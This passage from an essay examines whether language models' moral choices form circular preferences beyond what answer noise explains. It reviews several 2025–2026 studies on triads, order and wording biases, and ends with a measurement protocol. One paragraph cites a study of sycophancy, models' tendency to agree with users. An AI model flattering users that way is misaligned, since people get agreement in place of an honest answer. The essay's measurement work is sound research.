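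Suppose a person and a model both produce circles in 5% of triads. The person reverses 21% of their answers to adjacent pairs, meaning pairs of neighbours in a ranking, and the model reverses 4%. By the bound derived earlier, error can make at most half that share of triads circular. So if c is the share of cyclic triads and r is the reversal rate on adjacent pairs,

excess cycles ≥ c − r/2.

| | Person | Model |
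|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triads | 5% | 5% |
| Reversals on adjacent pairs | 21% | 4% |
| Most that noise could explain | 10.5% | 2% |
| Noise in Thurstone's model, evenly spaced options | about 2% | under 0.1% |
| Excess cycles | 0 to 3 points | 3 to 5 points |

Noise could explain all of the person's circles, so we have no evidence that they hold any circular preferences, though they still might. If their errors become as rare on wide gaps as Thurstone's model predicts, noise explains only about two of the five points.

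Noise explains at most two points for the model, so at least three must have another cause. The two are equal under the raw standard, but the model does worse after adjusting for noise. The model is much more reliable, though, so someone who mainly wants predictable answers might reasonably prefer it.

The extra three points could also come from the model having several consistent rankings, like Jim's adviser. If it picks one of ABC, BCA and CAB at random for every question, it will reverse 44% of its answers, so under the formula noise could make up to 22% of triads circular. But 33% will be circular, an excess of 11 points, even though none of the model's rankings is circular.

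The order of the options can mislead us here too. If a model always picks the first option in near-ties, a researcher who samples the same prompt twice will find no reversals. But if the survey assigns positions at random, a quarter of the triads made up of near-ties will be circular. These will all look like excess cycles unless the researcher also shuffles the positions in the repeats.

The number of triads and repeated pairs also matters. If 20 of the model's 400 separate triads are circular (5%), the 95% interval is 3.3% to 7.6%. If it reverses 32 of 800 repeated pairs (4%), the interval is 2.9% to 5.6%, so noise explains circles in at most 2.8% of triads. That is below the 3.3% lower bound for circles, so the model still has more circles than noise explains. With only 100 triads and 200 repeated pairs, the same percentages would be inconclusive, because the circle rate could be as low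 as 2.2% and noise could explain almost 4%.

### What researchers have measured

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 provide parts of this comparison. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) took characters from the Moral Machine, an online survey, and asked models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) asked models whether they approved of actions in moral dilemmas, then varied the form of the question.

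| Study | Models | Repeats | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models released by late 2024 | Ten samples per prompt, both orders | None for cycles |
| Chawla and colleagues | Seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B | Several samples, both orders, four wordings | Votes pooled across people |
| Huang | Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Opus 5 | Repeated samples, with order, wording and labels varied | Choice rates, for context only |
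| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast | Both orders, with probabilities instead of samples | None |

None of them measured how often individual people reversed their answers to the same items.

Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles. They used 500 outcomes, some moral and some not, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply as models got larger, and was below 1% for the largest. People might be just as consistent on options so far apart. By the earlier calculation, someone who gets 14% of neighbouring pairs wrong would produce cycles in only about 0.3% of triads if ten options were evenly spaced. But the team's method of choosing pairs favoured close ones, which should have made cycles more common. Without people's answers to the same pairs, we can't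 tell which effect was larger.

Wasson and colleagues tested whether each model's choices among seven moral wrongs fit a ranking. They queried five models between January and April 2026, with reasoning turned off. Each model made one set of choices for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. Of the resulting 60 sets, 36 fit a ranking, compared with an expected 0.24% if the choices were random. But a set fails if even one of its 35 triads is circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one. Many of the 24 failures could therefore come from near-ties.

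A stricter test required the model to favour one option in every pair with at least 90% probability, and those preferences had to fit a single ranking. Only eight of the 60 sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. People's choices on the controversial kidney pairs were 86–88% stable on average, so many people would fail this test too.

Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. This measure is also strict, because a single near-tie changing sides is enough to alter a ranking. But some changes were much larger. For Grok's fourth severity level, the two published rankings disagree on 18 of the 21 pairs.

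Wasson and colleagues have published each model's probabilities for every pair in both orders. Anyone could use these to calculate reversal rates and compare them with the number of cycles, which would give a first estimate of excess cycles for moral choices.

The Gemini study takes its seven principles from a 2025 study of people, which it cites as evidence that human moral judgement is transitive. It also warns that pooling answers can make inconsistent choices look consistent. Gemini's averaged choices fit a mixture of consistent rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets of choices did. The same could happen with people, so pooled human data are a poor standard for judging a single model.

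Chawla and colleagues came closest to separating cycles from noise. They fitted a curve that links the gap between two characters' overall scores to the chance of choosing one over the other, then simulated noisy answers from that curve and checked whether the real answers were less orderly. If answers are orderly, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. On the Moral Machine items, the average shortfall from this minimum was 3 to 9 percentage points larger in the real answers than in the simulated ones, depending on the model. The excess remained when the team held the wording and order fixed.

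But a model can show a large shortfall even when its choices don't form a circle. Some of the characters differ only in whether they are crossing the road legally. Suppose a model chooses to sacrifice a man crossing illegally (A) over the same man crossing legally (B) 99% of the time, B over a doctor (C) 50% of the time, and A over the doctor 55% of the time. The shortfall is 44 points, yet the choices fit the ranking A, B, C. This is the Paris and Rome problem again, so we can't use the result to work out how many circles need another explanation.

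Some of the violations are real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But violations also appeared when models compared the populations of US cities, where there is a correct order and no conflict of values. Denver seemed to rank third in some of the orderings inferred from DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers and 41st in another. Inconsistent knowledge can therefore produce much the same pattern as conflicting values.

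Chawla and colleagues conclude that several consistent rankings often explain a model's answers better than one noisy ranking. A model that answers each question in a new conversation may draw a new ranking every time, and can then contradict itself within a single survey. The team also inferred three rankings from the Moral Machine's human votes, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. Those votes came from many people, so the shares don't show how often any one person changed their ranking.

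### Order effects in newer models

Changes that have nothing to do with morals often affect models' answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites several audits in which changing only the order, wording or labels altered results on moral, cultural and political tests.

Huang measured such effects over 1.35 million trials at temperature 1, on a scale from −1 to +1. The largest was a bias of −0.91, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off showed when Huang changed "approve" to "oppose". About −0.70 of this was a pull towards the word "no", and the other −0.21 was a pull towards the option printed last. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one statistically significant effect. With so many effects tested, chance would produce some of these, but not effects as large as Sonnet's.

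Balancing the order doesn't remove every bias of this kind. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias on the usual test (−0.08), but Huang found a bias of +0.42 towards affirmative verdicts, whatever word or label expressed them. This bias shouldn't arise when a model chooses between two patients, since neither answer is affirmative, but it is a good reason not to compare people's pairwise choices with a model's yes-or-no answers.

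Reasoning before answering may reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong position effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but almost none in models that reason first, such as DeepSeek V3.2 with its thinking mode on. Huang found that reasoning changed the biases without eliminating them. The results may differ because the position-bias study used general tasks, where reasoning can often find a correct answer. A moral near-tie may have no correct answer, so position can have more influence on the choice.

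Other models look very stable. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, found that for 83% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws, across both orders. The average bias towards the first option was only about two percentage points, although GPT-5 mini showed order effects of up to 23 points on yes-or-no follow-up questions. People also repeat themselves almost perfectly on easy questions, so we would need people's answers to the same questions before calling these models more stable than people.

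### A minimum protocol

Unfair comparisons with people are an old problem in this field. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that systems for understanding language had outperformed people. It described flaws that favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair, and concluded that the evidence supported neither the claim nor its opposite. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, how they recruited them, what the conditions were, and how the test differed from the model's. A comparison of moral consistency should report all of that and also include:

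- **The same pairs for both sides, arranged in complete triads.** Some triads should be easy and others close. Researchers should avoid near-identical options, because the bound on noise can fail for them.
- **At least two answers to every pair.** People should give both within one session, mixed in among other questions. The model should give each in a new conversation, at a stated temperature above zero, unless its probabilities are available.
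- **Random positions on both sides.** Researchers should shuffle the patients and their features in the same way for people and models, then report reversals separately for repeats with the same order and repeats with the order swapped.
- **Exclusion rules set in advance, with results before and after.** For people, these cover failed attention checks and suspected AI-written answers. For a model, they cover refusals and unreadable answers, since a model that declines the hardest pairs will look more consistent on the rest.
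- **Intervals for the reversal and circle rates of both sides.** These should reflect the number of people and triads, not just the number of answers. As Huang points out, asking a model about the same few dilemmas a million times gives precise figures for those dilemmas but doesn't add new ones.

A 60-item session has room for nine triads shown twice and two attention checks. Covering 400 triads would therefore take at least 45 people, and preferably several times that many, because some people are much less reliable than others.
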